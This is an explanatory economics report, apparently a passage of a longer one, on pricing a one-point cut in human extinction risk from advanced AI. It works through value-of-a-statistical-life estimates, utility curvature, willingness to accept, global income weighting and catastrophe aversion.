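# How much a one-point cut in extinction risk is worth

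## What a one-point cut is and how small risks of death are priced

Since the late 1960s, economists have studied how much to spend on safety by asking what people will pay to make their own deaths slightly less likely. Governments now use the resulting estimates when they write rules on air pollution, car design or workplace hazards. Economists developed the method for small risks to scattered individuals. A newer question is whether it can also value a cut in extinction risk, which is the probability that everyone dies within a stated period. This report is particularly concerned with the risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) kills everyone.

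About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, so a policy that lowers the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point prevents 83 million deaths in expectation, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. This figure is an average across possible futures, weighted by their probability. In any one future, the risk kills either everyone or no one. The figure counts only deaths among people now alive. It leaves out people not yet born, whom many philosophers also care about, and the permanent losses short of extinction, such as a collapse with no recovery, that philosophers include in the wider idea of existential risk.

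### Points, proportions and periods

A percentage point is an absolute change in a probability. A cut from 95% to 94% is one point, and so is a cut from 2% to 1%. The starting figure (95% or 2%) is the baseline risk. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or a 1 in 10,000 chance. With 8.3 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk equals 830,000 expected deaths.

Relative changes can look nothing like absolute ones:

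| Change in extinction risk | Absolute cut | Relative cut in the risk | Relative rise in the chance of survival | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 1 point | 1.1% | 20% | 83 million |
| 50% to 49% | 1 point | 2% | 2% | 83 million |
| 2% to 1% | 1 point | 50% | 1% | 83 million |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 1 basis point | 50% | 0.01% | 830,000 |

So listeners learn very little from hearing that a safety measure "halves the risk" unless they also know the baseline. Someone who is nearly certain of disaster can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a 1% relative cut, even though it raises the chance of survival by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. All the one-point cuts in the table prevent the same number of expected deaths, but whether they should be priced the same is a separate and harder question.

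A probability of extinction also needs a period. One percent per decade is about 0.1% per year, while a constant 1% per year adds up to 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century. (The total for the century is less than 100% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived until then.) A world that faces a 2% risk every year for a hundred years has a 13.3% chance of surviving the century. Lowering the risk to 1% in one of those years raises that chance by about 0.14 of a point. Lowering it to 1% in every year raises the chance to 36.6%, a gain of 23 points. People could fairly describe either change as "a one-point cut in annual risk".

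Any constant annual risk, however small, makes extinction certain eventually. It therefore only makes sense to put the total risk over all time below 100% if you expect the annual risk to fall towards zero fairly quickly. The figure of 83 million fits the simplest case, which is a single one-point cut in the total risk over a period short enough that most of the people at risk are alive today.

Published estimates of AI extinction risk (often called p(doom)) vary enormously and rarely cover the same period. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions) put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gave 10% to 20% within thirty years in a BBC interview in December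 2024. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, would not commit to a figure but thought that even 1% would justify economically large action. Nobody can check these estimates against a record of past extinctions, and they are cited here only to show that some people believe the figures at each end of the table above.

### The value of a statistical life

The modern method began with a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling, *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*. Before then, analysts commonly valued a life by the earnings lost to death, which makes a pensioner's life worth close to nothing. Schelling distinguished the death of a known individual from a statistical death. People will send money for a sick child's operation after reading the child's story, but hardly anyone is moved when a tax cut leaves hospitals slightly worse and a few more unnamed patients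 die. For statistical deaths, Schelling argued, we should ask the people at risk what reducing the risk is worth to them.

EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a question-and-answer page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, has the standard example. Take 100,000 people, each of whom would pay $100 to lower their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. If all of them get the reduction, one fewer person in the group will die that year on average. Together they would pay $10 million for that, and economists call the $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL). In symbols, with willingness to pay (WTP) as the most a person would give up for the reduction:

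VSL = WTP ÷ cut in the risk of death = $100 ÷ 0.00001 = $10 million.

The name "value of a statistical life" is often misunderstood. VSL is a rate of exchange between money and risk, and it holds only for small changes around a person's present situation. Nobody in the example has $10 million, and nobody has said what they would pay to escape certain death or offered to die for that sum. EPA once proposed a different unit, dollars per "micro-risk", where a micro-risk is a one in a million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million is $10 per micro-risk, which is the same rate but sounds less like the price of a life.

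The size of the risks matters a lot for extinction, because economists have collected their evidence on payments for much smaller cuts. EPA's rules typically lower a person's risk of death by amounts ranging up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and the evidence covers cuts in and below that range. One percentage point is 1 in 100, which is ten times the top of the range and a thousand times the cut in the standard example.

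### Reading the price from wages

Economists mainly measure VSL by inferring it from what people do (revealed preference) or by asking them directly (stated preference). Some revealed-preference studies use purchases of smoke detectors, bicycle helmets and safer cars, but the largest body of work is on jobs. If workers know that one job is more dangerous than another and can choose between them, employers should have to pay extra to fill the more dangerous one. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential.

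Peter Dorman and Leslie Boden criticize this research, but their report *Risk Without Reward*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers' interests, describes the usual procedure fairly. The researcher takes survey data on many workers and fits an equation that predicts each worker's wage, normally its logarithm, from age, education, experience, marital status, gender and the rate of fatal accidents in the worker's industry and occupation. The coefficient on the fatality rate estimates danger pay, which is how much more a worker earns when that rate rises and the other predictors stay the same. If the coefficient implies 2% more pay for each additional death per 10,000 workers a year, someone on $60,000 would earn $1,200 more for that added risk. Dividing $1,200 by 1 in 10,000 gives a VSL of $12 million.

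Strictly speaking, the wage premium measures willingness to accept, the least a worker will take for bearing extra risk. For tiny risks, standard theory predicts that this amount will be close to willingness to pay, and agencies use the two interchangeably, but the prediction does not extend to large risks.

Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in many ways besides the danger, and so do the people who take them, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in pay to the danger alone. *Randomized Safety Inspections and Risk Exposure on the Job* (Lee and Taylor, 2017) avoids much of this problem by using random inspections. Between 1987 and 1997, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, picked factories at random within twenty high-risk industries and sent inspectors without warning. The visits often took several days, workers could see them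 happening, and the factory had to fix most violations within thirty days. Since chance decided which factories were inspected (given their industry, size, state and inspection history), a later gap in pay between inspected and uninspected factories should come from the inspection rather than from hidden differences in the workforce.

Lee and Taylor matched OSHA's records to confidential Census data, which gave them a sample of 65,700 plants. Inspections cut the fatality risk at a plant by about half. Production workers' wages afterwards were 2% to 3% lower than they would otherwise have been, which implies a VSL of $6 million to $8 million in 2016 dollars. Adding fringe benefits, which made up as much as 35% of the compensation for risk, raised the estimate to between $8 million and $10 million.

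A rough calculation shows where such a number comes from. In the industries that OSHA targeted, 27.7 workers in 100,000 died on the job each year, so halving the risk prevents about 14 deaths per 100,000 workers a year. Assuming a production worker made $40,000 a year, a 2.5% drop in pay is $1,000. Dividing $1,000 by 14 in 100,000 gives $7.1 million per death prevented.

### Does danger pay exist?

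Dorman has argued for decades that most of the wage evidence is an illusion. In *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, Dorman and Hagstrom (1998) added information about workers' industries to a standard American household survey from 1982, and the estimated danger pay changed dramatically. Some industries are both hazardous and well paid, perhaps because they are profitable and their workers can bargain for a share. An equation without industry variables will wrongly attribute that extra pay to danger. Their strongest finding was that nonunion workers in riskier jobs seemed to earn less, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

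Dorman and Boden also object that workers often do not know the risks and that employers have a reason to hide them. The risk variable is an average over a large group of workers, so it may be badly wrong for any one of them, and it leaves out fatal diseases, which kill far more workers than accidents do. The theory also assumes full employment and that a worker who dislikes the hazards of a job can move to another without loss. Even in the published estimates, white, native-born and unionized workers get more extra pay for danger than Black, immigrant and nonunion workers. Dorman and Boden think bargaining power explains this better than differences in taste for risk, and it is hard to see why a janitor on poverty pay would value survival so much less than a unionized machinist.

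Economists in the field accept much of this. Lee and Taylor wrote that measurement error and hidden differences between jobs have "plagued" the wage studies, whose VSLs run from $1 million to over $23 million. Their own results from factory data were no longer stable when they used the usual national-average risk figures. Black and Kniesner, in *On the Measurement of Job Risk in Hedonic Wage Models* (2003), compared the common sources of job-risk data and concluded that most of them measure the risks workers face poorly. Random errors in the risk variable pull the estimated wage premium towards zero, which makes VSL too low, while missing industry variables probably push it up. Black and Kniesner found errors that were not random, so the bias could go either way.

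W. Kip Viscusi, the economist most closely tied to the wage method, has defended it throughout. Kniesner and Viscusi, in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (2022), call the wage differential the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own health and safety. Kniesner had himself documented the poor risk data two decades earlier, and better data are now central to the defence. Since the 1990s the US government has counted all fatal injuries at work, checking each death against several records, and the newer studies use this count instead of the older, patchier sources.

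Better risk data cannot by itself correct for publication bias. Researchers expect danger pay to be positive, so a study that finds none, or the wrong sign, may never reach a journal. The imprecise studies that do get published will then tend to be those that got a high number by luck. Statisticians look for this by plotting estimates against their margins of error. If the less precise studies report systematically larger values, they estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. Hristos Doucouliagos, T. D. Stanley and Margaret Giles did this in *Are Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life Exaggerated?* (2012) and cut the average wage-based VSL by 70% to 80%. In his reply, *The Role of Publication Selection Bias in Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life* (2015), Viscusi agreed that the correction often lowers the average substantially, but found higher corrected values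 in studies that used the newer fatality counts. The margins of error on those values were wide enough to include the figures US agencies were using.

The argument resumed in January 2026, when Andrew Gelman sided with Dorman in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* and complained that a newspaper had presented danger pay as settled fact. Readers replied that Dorman had been right about the crude regressions of the 1990s, but that better designs, including Lee and Taylor's, do find higher pay for dangerous work. One sceptic still asked whose pay had fallen after the inspections, and whether it was only that of new hires, and wanted case studies of factories where this had happened.

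Dorman's critique of the older regressions looks largely correct. The stronger claim, that there is no danger pay at all, is hard to reconcile with the inspection results. But those results come from one study of American factories several decades ago, and even a good estimate of what those workers gave up for safety is not a universal price of risk.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can be used to value small reductions in risk without labour-market data. Researchers typically describe a risk and a product or programme that would lower it by, say, 1 in 10,000, then ask whether the respondent would buy it at a given price. They vary the price between respondents and estimate average willingness to pay from the share who say yes at each price. Surveys can include retired people, children's parents and anyone else with no wage to study, and can cover illnesses such as cancer as well as workplace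 accidents. However, respondents don't have to hand over any money, and the amount they say they would pay tends to rise far less than it should as the risk reduction gets bigger.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has assembled the largest collection of evidence from both surveys and observed behaviour. Its *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* (2025) covers more than 4,000 estimates from 277 studies in 49 countries, and its recommended values are based on about 2,400 estimates from 2009 to 2023. The choice between surveys and observed behaviour made no significant difference to the results. This weakens Dorman's attack in practice, because a government that rejected every wage study would still get a VSL in the millions from surveys alone. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence that the number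 is right, since they have separate faults and could agree by accident.

### What governments use, and how it depends on income

As of March 2026, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date, puts VSL at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department has since raised it for inflation and real income growth without changing the underlying method. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gets a similar figure from a separate review of the literature. Its *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for risk changes in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million.

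EPA's default is older and lower, at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or a bit under $12 million after inflation. It is based on 26 studies, 21 of them wage studies, that the agency gathered in the 1990s. In the third edition of its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) concedes that the studies are dated and may reflect "obsolete preferences for risk and income". The official American figures draw on overlapping research, so their closeness is only limited evidence that they are accurate. The HHS range, where the top is more than three times the bottom, better reflects the uncertainty.

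The spread is far wider internationally, mostly because incomes differ. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*, a chapter of the 2025 study, gives $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union, $2.7 million for the world and about $1 million for low- and middle-income countries. To move a value from one country to another, the OECD recommends an income elasticity of 1, meaning that a country with half the income gets half the VSL. W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman, in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Their average VSLs range from $107,000 in the poorest group of countries to $6.4 million in the richest. Many poor countries have no local study, so their figures are extrapolated from richer countries.

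These gaps reflect what people can afford. They do not show that Malawians want to live less than Norwegians do. The distinction may not matter much for a national road budget, since the same people pay and benefit. But it matters a great deal for a risk to the whole planet, because valuing everyone at the American figure instead of the global one roughly triples the answer. The OECD lets values differ by country by default, but allows that a single value could be reasonable for policies that affect many countries at once, such as climate policies. A single value seems at least as reasonable for a cut in extinction risk.

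### From a price to a decision

Policymakers use VSL in cost-benefit analysis. The analyst adds up what everyone affected would pay for a policy's benefits and compares that with its total costs. The policy passes the test if the benefits are larger, because the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off. The test doesn't require them to do so, which is why EPA says that it leaves out the distribution of gains and losses and cannot settle a decision alone. Federal agencies must still run it for any rule with an effect on the economy of $100 million or more a year, and VSL often determines the result. Lee and Taylor cite a White House review of 115 major regulations in which lower mortality accounted for up to 70% of total benefits.

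Many benefits arrive years after the costs, so analysts discount them, counting a future dollar as worth less than a present one by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. HHS reports results at 3% and 7%. The OECD's procedure is to raise the VSL in line with expected income growth, then discount the result back to today. In Kearsley's tables, income growth raises the central VSL from $14.1 million in 2026 to $15.6 million in 2035. Preventing one expected death in 2035 is therefore worth $12.0 million today at a 3% discount rate and $8.5 million at 7%. The gap widens with longer delays, and over a century the choice of rate can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

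Discounting also matters when analysts price years of life rather than whole lives. An American aged 40 can expect 40.7 more years. At a 3% discount rate, those years have a present value of 23.1 years, and $14.1 million divided by 23.1 gives $611,000 per year of life. At 7%, the present value falls to 13.7 years, which raises the figure to $1.03 million.

In February 2026, the Consumer Product Safety Commission withdrew 2024 guidance that had set the VSL for people under 18 at about $26 million, twice the adult value, in its sensitivity analyses. In its Federal Register notice (2026), the commission objected that the doubling rested on only four surveys, half of them from outside the United States, and that a person's VSL would halve on turning 18.

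EPA went further in a rule on gas turbines published on January 15. It stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, though it will still estimate the reductions in emissions, as Arnold & Porter's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) explains. EPA said its past practice gave the public "a false sense of precision", a phrase quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). Its complaint was mainly about the modelling of pollution and its effects on health. EPA did not announce a new VSL, and the transport and health departments both raised theirs.

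Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA has reported the uncertainty for decades, with ranges and sensitivity tests that outside scientists reviewed. They add that compliance costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still counts those in dollars. When an analysis gives a dollar figure for costs but not for benefits, the benefits tend to be treated as zero. AI extinction risk is far more uncertain than the harm from fine particles, which epidemiologists have studied for decades. An official who followed EPA's new rule consistently would therefore never put a dollar value on reducing that risk, but would still put one on the costs of slowing AI down or making it safer.

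## What one point is worth when everyone is at risk

The quickest way to price a one-point cut in extinction risk for the United States is to treat it like any other safety policy. About 340 million Americans would each have a one-point higher chance of survival. At a round value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, that is worth $100,000 per person and $34 trillion in total, more than the US economy produces in a year. At the Department of Transportation's current VSL of $14.2 million, the total is $48 trillion.

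Both numbers are suspect. If the average American consumes about $56,000 a year, even the lower total assumes that people would pay nearly two years' worth of consumption for a one-point increase in their chance of survival, which few could afford even if they wanted to.

### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley calculate the value of a much smaller cut the way a federal agency would. They imagine the US government spending $400 billion over a decade to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They judge that this would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

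With a world population of up to 9 billion, an American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 of a point therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 of a point. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 American deaths in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range when Shulman and Thornley wrote, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays all the costs at once, while the benefit arrives only at the end of the decade. Ten years of discounting at 7% cuts the benefit to $646 billion, which still exceeds $400 billion. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is enough for the programme to pass the test.

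Those assumptions were deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley think half a point is a better estimate of the cut. With that estimate, a VSL of $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, more than twenty times the cost. This sum excludes the value of future generations, partly because Shulman and Thornley think voters would never accept a budget that gave it overwhelming weight.

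The arithmetic is sound, but the size of the cut is a judgement, since nobody has measured it. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and say it is plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a cut of 0.1 of a point. On the harsh assumptions, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 of a point, so their conclusion holds if the true cut is 35% smaller than 0.1 but not if it is 50% smaller.

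The 0.5-point cut looks harder to defend from Shulman and Thornley's own inputs. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), which come to about 1.85% per decade. A 0.5-point cut would remove more than a quarter of that. But about $300 billion of the $320 billion they itemise goes on pandemics, which contribute only 0.3 of a point per decade on Ord's figures. AI, the largest risk on the list, gets up to $10 billion. Ord's pandemic figure covers only existential catastrophes, and Shulman and Thornley would raise it to include disasters that kill billions without ending civilization, which makes the cut easier to defend. Even so, it would need either a much higher pandemic risk or remarkable results from the relatively small sums for AI and nuclear weapons.

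Shulman and Thornley also check the answer without VSL. Health economists often value treatments by the quality-adjusted life year, a year of life in full health. At $100,000 per year of life, a 0.1-point cut a decade from now is worth $412 billion, so the programme only just passes. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, which they consider badly out of date, the whole programme would fail on these assumptions. They think many of its parts would still be worth funding.

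### Why the multiplication breaks down

VSL holds only for small changes because each further dollar a person gives up hurts more than the last. Someone who pays $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 cut in risk gives up restaurant meals or part of a holiday. After they have given up $30,000, the next thousand comes out of rent and food. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula for how much well-being a person gets from each level of consumption. Marginal utility, the extra well-being from one more dollar of consumption, rises steeply as consumption falls.

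A common utility function is u(c) = constant − 1/c, where c is consumption in a year. Marginal utility is then 1/c², so if a person's consumption halves, losing another dollar reduces their well-being four times as much. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year and has a VSL of about $10 million, remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption at that level, or 180c. Multiplying by the marginal utility of 1/c² converts this to 180/c units of well-being. A cut of D in the risk of death is therefore worth 180D/c.

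Now let the person pay for it with a share x of one year's consumption. Well-being that year falls from constant − 1/c to constant − 1/((1 − x)c), a loss of (1/c) × x/(1 − x). The person should be willing to pay until the loss equals the gain:

x/(1 − x) = 180D, and so x = 180D/(1 + 180D).

When D is small, the denominator is almost 1, so the answer is almost exactly what VSL gives. However large D gets, the answer stays below 100%.

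| Cut in risk | VSL × cut, as a share of one year's consumption | Most the person would pay from one year | Most the person would pay per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.8% | 1.8% ($990) | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 15% ($8,500) | 1.8% |
| 1 in 100 (one point) | 180% | 64% ($36,000) | 15% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,800% | 95% ($53,000) | 64% |

The last column spreads the payment evenly over ten years without discounting, which replaces 180D with 18D in the formula. Americans would give up about $12 trillion in total for one point if they had to pay in a single year. Over ten years they would pay $2.9 trillion a year, or $29 trillion in all, which is much closer to the original $34 trillion. The simple multiplication is therefore wrong mainly because it ignores limits on how fast people could pay.

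Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, used the same utility curve in the first months of the pandemic. They asked how much of a year's consumption Americans should be willing to give up to avoid a virus that would otherwise kill 0.81% of them. They valued a year of life at six years of consumption, and the average victim would have lost 14.5 years. Multiplying the three numbers gives 70.5% of a year's consumption, but allowing for falling marginal utility reduces this to 41.3%. Extinction would kill children and the elderly alike, so its average victim would lose more years of life than the average Covid victim did. A one-point cut in extinction risk is therefore worth more than avoiding the 0.81% death rate they studied.

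The one-year answer depends on how sharply the utility curve bends, which nobody knows well. A person would pay 83% of a year's consumption for one point under logarithmic utility, which bends more gently, and 53% under a steeper curve with marginal utility of 1/c³. If the payment is spread over ten years, the same three curves give between 14% and 16% a year. Raising the VSL by 42%, from $10 million to $14.2 million, lifts the one-year payment only from 64% to 72%, and the ten-year payment from 15% to 20%.

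Shulman and Thornley's larger estimate needs the same correction, because a 0.5-point cut lowers each American's risk by about 28 in 10,000, well above the range that VSL studies cover. Putting their inputs through the formula reduces the benefit-cost ratio from 20 to about 14, which is still well above break-even. Economic models built for AI risk tend to include the curvature from the start. Charles Jones's model is one example, and *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reports that in his model it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

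### Would anyone really pay two-thirds of a year's income?

James Hammitt, a Harvard economist who has worked on VSL for decades, doubts it. In *Valuing mortality risk in the time of covid-19* (2020), he takes a household with $60,000 to spend and a VSL of $10 million, and assumes VSL falls in proportion to the money left. The household would pay $990 for a 1 in 10,000 cut in this year's risk of death, a little over $9,000 for 1 in 1,000, and more than $48,000 for 1 in 100. He finds paying $9,000 conceivable and paying $48,000 implausible, since a typical American household with that income already spends about $54,000 a year, a third of it on housing. Even if VSL falls much faster with wealth, at the top of the range that studies have found, the household would still pay about $31,000 for the 1 in 100 cut.

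Hammitt suggests that people may keep mental budgets and refuse to spend more than, say, a fifth of their income on safety, however good the offer. Or the model may be right, and people really would spend all their savings to avoid a 1% chance of dying. There is little evidence for either explanation. Many American families do go bankrupt over medical bills. In a survey by Shrime and colleagues (2018) that Hammitt describes, people imagined having a fatal disease and chose between treatments with different chances of cure and of financial ruin. On average, they valued a gain in the chance of cure five times as much as an equal gain in the chance of staying solvent. But someone with a fatal disease is in a different position from a healthy person with a mortgage who faces a 1% risk of dying.

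If people cap their safety spending at a fifth of income, the one-year price of one point for the United States falls from $12 trillion to about $4 trillion. The ten-year price doesn't change, because 15% of income is under the cap, and this is a good reason to prefer it. Households with few savings can't easily spread a payment over ten years on their own, but governments can borrow for them, as Hammitt points out. Hall and colleagues note that a society can also cut investment so that present consumption falls less, which moves part of the cost to later years.

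Poorer people die younger, partly because they spend less on things that keep them alive, so paying to reduce one risk raises others. Hammitt cites an estimate by W. Kip Viscusi that people spend roughly a fifth of each extra dollar on reducing their risk of death. If so, someone who pays the full value of a risk reduction gets only about 80% of the reduction. The offset would probably be bigger for payments as large as these.

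### What people would accept instead

All of this assumes that the public has to pay for its safety, which is reasonable for an asteroid. But identifiable companies create the risk from AI, and many people would say that the public has a right not to be exposed to it and that the companies should have to buy the public's consent. On that view, the right measure is willingness to accept (WTA) rather than WTP.

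In experiments, WTA exceeds WTP by much more than standard theory predicts for small changes. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A new meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA disparity*, pooled studies that had measured both for the same good and found that hypothetical questions alone could not explain the gap. According to Hammitt's slides, *Valuing Health Risks*, WTA in these studies averaged 3.3 times WTP across all goods, but 1.6 times for ordinary private goods and 5.1 times for health and safety, the last based on 41 experiments. Guria, Leung and colleagues (2005) describe large gaps as common in VSL research too.

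One explanation is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Another is that the gap widens when a good has no close substitute, as Guria and colleagues note, and survival has no close substitute. Hammitt lists the gap among several reasons to doubt that people know their own preferences about health risks. Some people who demand huge sums in surveys may be objecting to the idea of selling their safety.

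In the worked example, no sum of money spent in a single year would persuade the person to accept an extra one-point risk of death, though the same person would pay only $36,000 to remove one. The curve constant − 1/c flattens out as consumption rises, so even unlimited riches for one year add at most 1/c to the person's well-being. Since the person's life is worth 180/c, that gain can offset an added risk of at most 1 in 180, or 0.56%. Compensation becomes possible if it is spread over ten years, at an extra 22% of consumption each year, compared with the 15% a year that the person would pay. Under this model, the gap between the two amounts is big for large risks and almost zero for small ones, whereas the gap in the experiments was a factor of five with much smaller stakes, so it is hard to justify simply multiplying the $34 trillion by five.

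In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the highest chance of extinction from AI that a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They assume that advanced AI would either kill everyone immediately or raise growth from 1.75% to 30% a year forever, and they discount future well-being at 3% a year. The highest acceptable chance is 45% with logarithmic utility, 0.28% with a somewhat steeper curve, and about 0.001% with the curve used in the worked example.

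The lowest of these figures deserve little weight. They depend on Growiec and Prettner setting well-being to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that they put present consumption at about 47,000 times that level. On the steepest curve, that makes one year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, whereas Hall and colleagues estimated six from the VSL evidence. Even so, riches compensate poorly for a risk of death once marginal utility falls quickly, and small changes in the assumed curve can move the answer from "almost half" to "almost nothing".

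A right not to be exposed is also impractical, because if every person must agree, anyone who would refuse all compensation can veto the technology for everyone, including people who hope AI will cure their disease. Democracies don't usually give individuals that power over shared risks, but they sometimes put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The gap between WTA and WTP shows that the placement of that burden can matter more than whether VSL is $7 million or $14 million.

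### A price for the world

An American budget leaves out about 96% of the people at risk. A global figure needs a VSL for everyone, and *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* gives average VSLs for four groups of countries, grouped by income. The populations below are approximate.

| Income group | People | Average VSL | Value of one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 billion | $107,000 | $0.7 trillion |
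| Lower-middle | 3.3 billion | $420,000 | $14 trillion |
| Upper-middle | 2.8 billion | $1.2 million | $34 trillion |
| High | 1.5 billion | $6.4 million | $96 trillion |
| World | 8.3 billion | $1.7 million | $144 trillion |

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the multiplication again gives more than a full year's output. Using the OECD's newer world average of $2.7 million raises the total to $224 trillion, and applying $10 million to everyone raises it to $830 trillion. The curvature applies here too. If VSL is proportional to income, everyone's remaining life is worth the same number of years of consumption, so the earlier shares of 64% of one year's consumption, or about 15% a year for ten years, hold in every country.

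That proportionality is uncertain. Masterman and Viscusi, in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, found from surveys that a 1% rise in income goes with a rise of about 1% in VSL in poorer countries but only 0.55% in richer ones. US agencies use 0.4% to 0.6% for income growth at home. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, warn that such figures look "nonsensical" when applied to much poorer populations. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone who lives on $600 a year, a hundredth of an American income of $60,000, would have a VSL of $1 million, a tenth of the American one. That person would supposedly pay $100, a sixth of a year's income, for a 1 in 10,000 cut in risk, while the American would pay a sixtieth of a year's income for the same cut.

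In the table, a person in a low-income country counts one-sixtieth as much as a person in a high-income one. Many people reasonably find this repugnant, because being poor doesn't make death less bad. The usual reply is that if a government valued its poor citizens' safety at the American rate and taxed them to pay for it, it would be taking money they would rather spend on food or a clinic.

The reply works only when the beneficiaries pay. If rich countries pay for AI safety, nobody in Malawi goes without food because of it, and a poor person's small budget is little guide to how much the protection is worth. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's dollar. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth sixty times as much to someone with one-sixtieth of the income, and the weighted value of a life comes out roughly equal everywhere. Hammitt observes in his slides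 that adding up benefits across people always requires a common measure, and that any choice of measure is arbitrary. The measure used in WTP is purchasing power.

Extinction would kill rich and poor together, so no project to prevent it has to choose between them. The VSL an analyst picks therefore scales the value of every such project by the same factor, but it matters when extinction risk competes with other causes. On the income-adjusted figures, preventing an expected death from extinction is worth $1.7 million on average, while preventing a malaria death in a low-income country is worth $107,000. A charity that set its budget using these figures would favour extinction risk sixteen to one before considering any evidence on what the money could achieve.

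Since everyone benefits from a safer world, each country has an incentive to let the others pay. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 of a point. On their harsh assumptions, the measure is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would turn it down. But a group of countries could split the cost so that each gained more than it paid. Shulman and Thornley also see a case for counting foreign lives directly. The Biden administration did this for climate change when it included damage to other countries in its estimate of the harm from carbon emissions.

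### Should many deaths at once count for more?

So far, 83 million expected deaths from a one-point extinction risk have had the same value as 83 million separate deaths. Standard cost-benefit analysis always treats them the same, because it multiplies expected deaths by VSL, regardless of how many would happen together. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) ask whether it should. They call one risk more catastrophic than another if the average death toll is the same but the possible tolls are more spread out. Someone who prefers the less catastrophic risk is catastrophe averse.

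The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares three environmental problems. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Each kills 200 people on average. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because losing 200 million people, two-thirds of the American population, would do more than a million times the damage of losing 200. A society that loses 200 people carries on much as before, but if it loses two-thirds of its members, it may not be able to feed the rest.

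Thomas Schelling's 1968 essay has an example that points the other way. A family of four must fly, and one of four planes is defective, though nobody knows which. Each person's chance of dying is the same however they split up among the planes. Schelling thought they should all take the same plane, because then none of them would be left to mourn the others.

When researchers ask people to choose between such risks for others, most show the opposite of catastrophe aversion. In 13 of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, people preferred the more catastrophic risk. In three they preferred the less catastrophic one, and the other three were mixed. In a study of safety on the London Underground, 67% of 222 people thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20% thought the opposite. The exceptions include a group of 22 French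 officials and a study of nuclear power, where dread of the technology may explain the result.

Fairness seems to account for some of these answers. In one experiment, 53 participants had to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone the same weak dose, or give half a strong dose and the other half nothing. The expected number of deaths was 10 either way. All but one participant chose equal doses, even though this made very high and very low death tolls more likely. The engineer and decision theorist Ralph Keeney had shown in 1980 that, in general, a planner who wants to share risks equally cannot also always avoid catastrophes.

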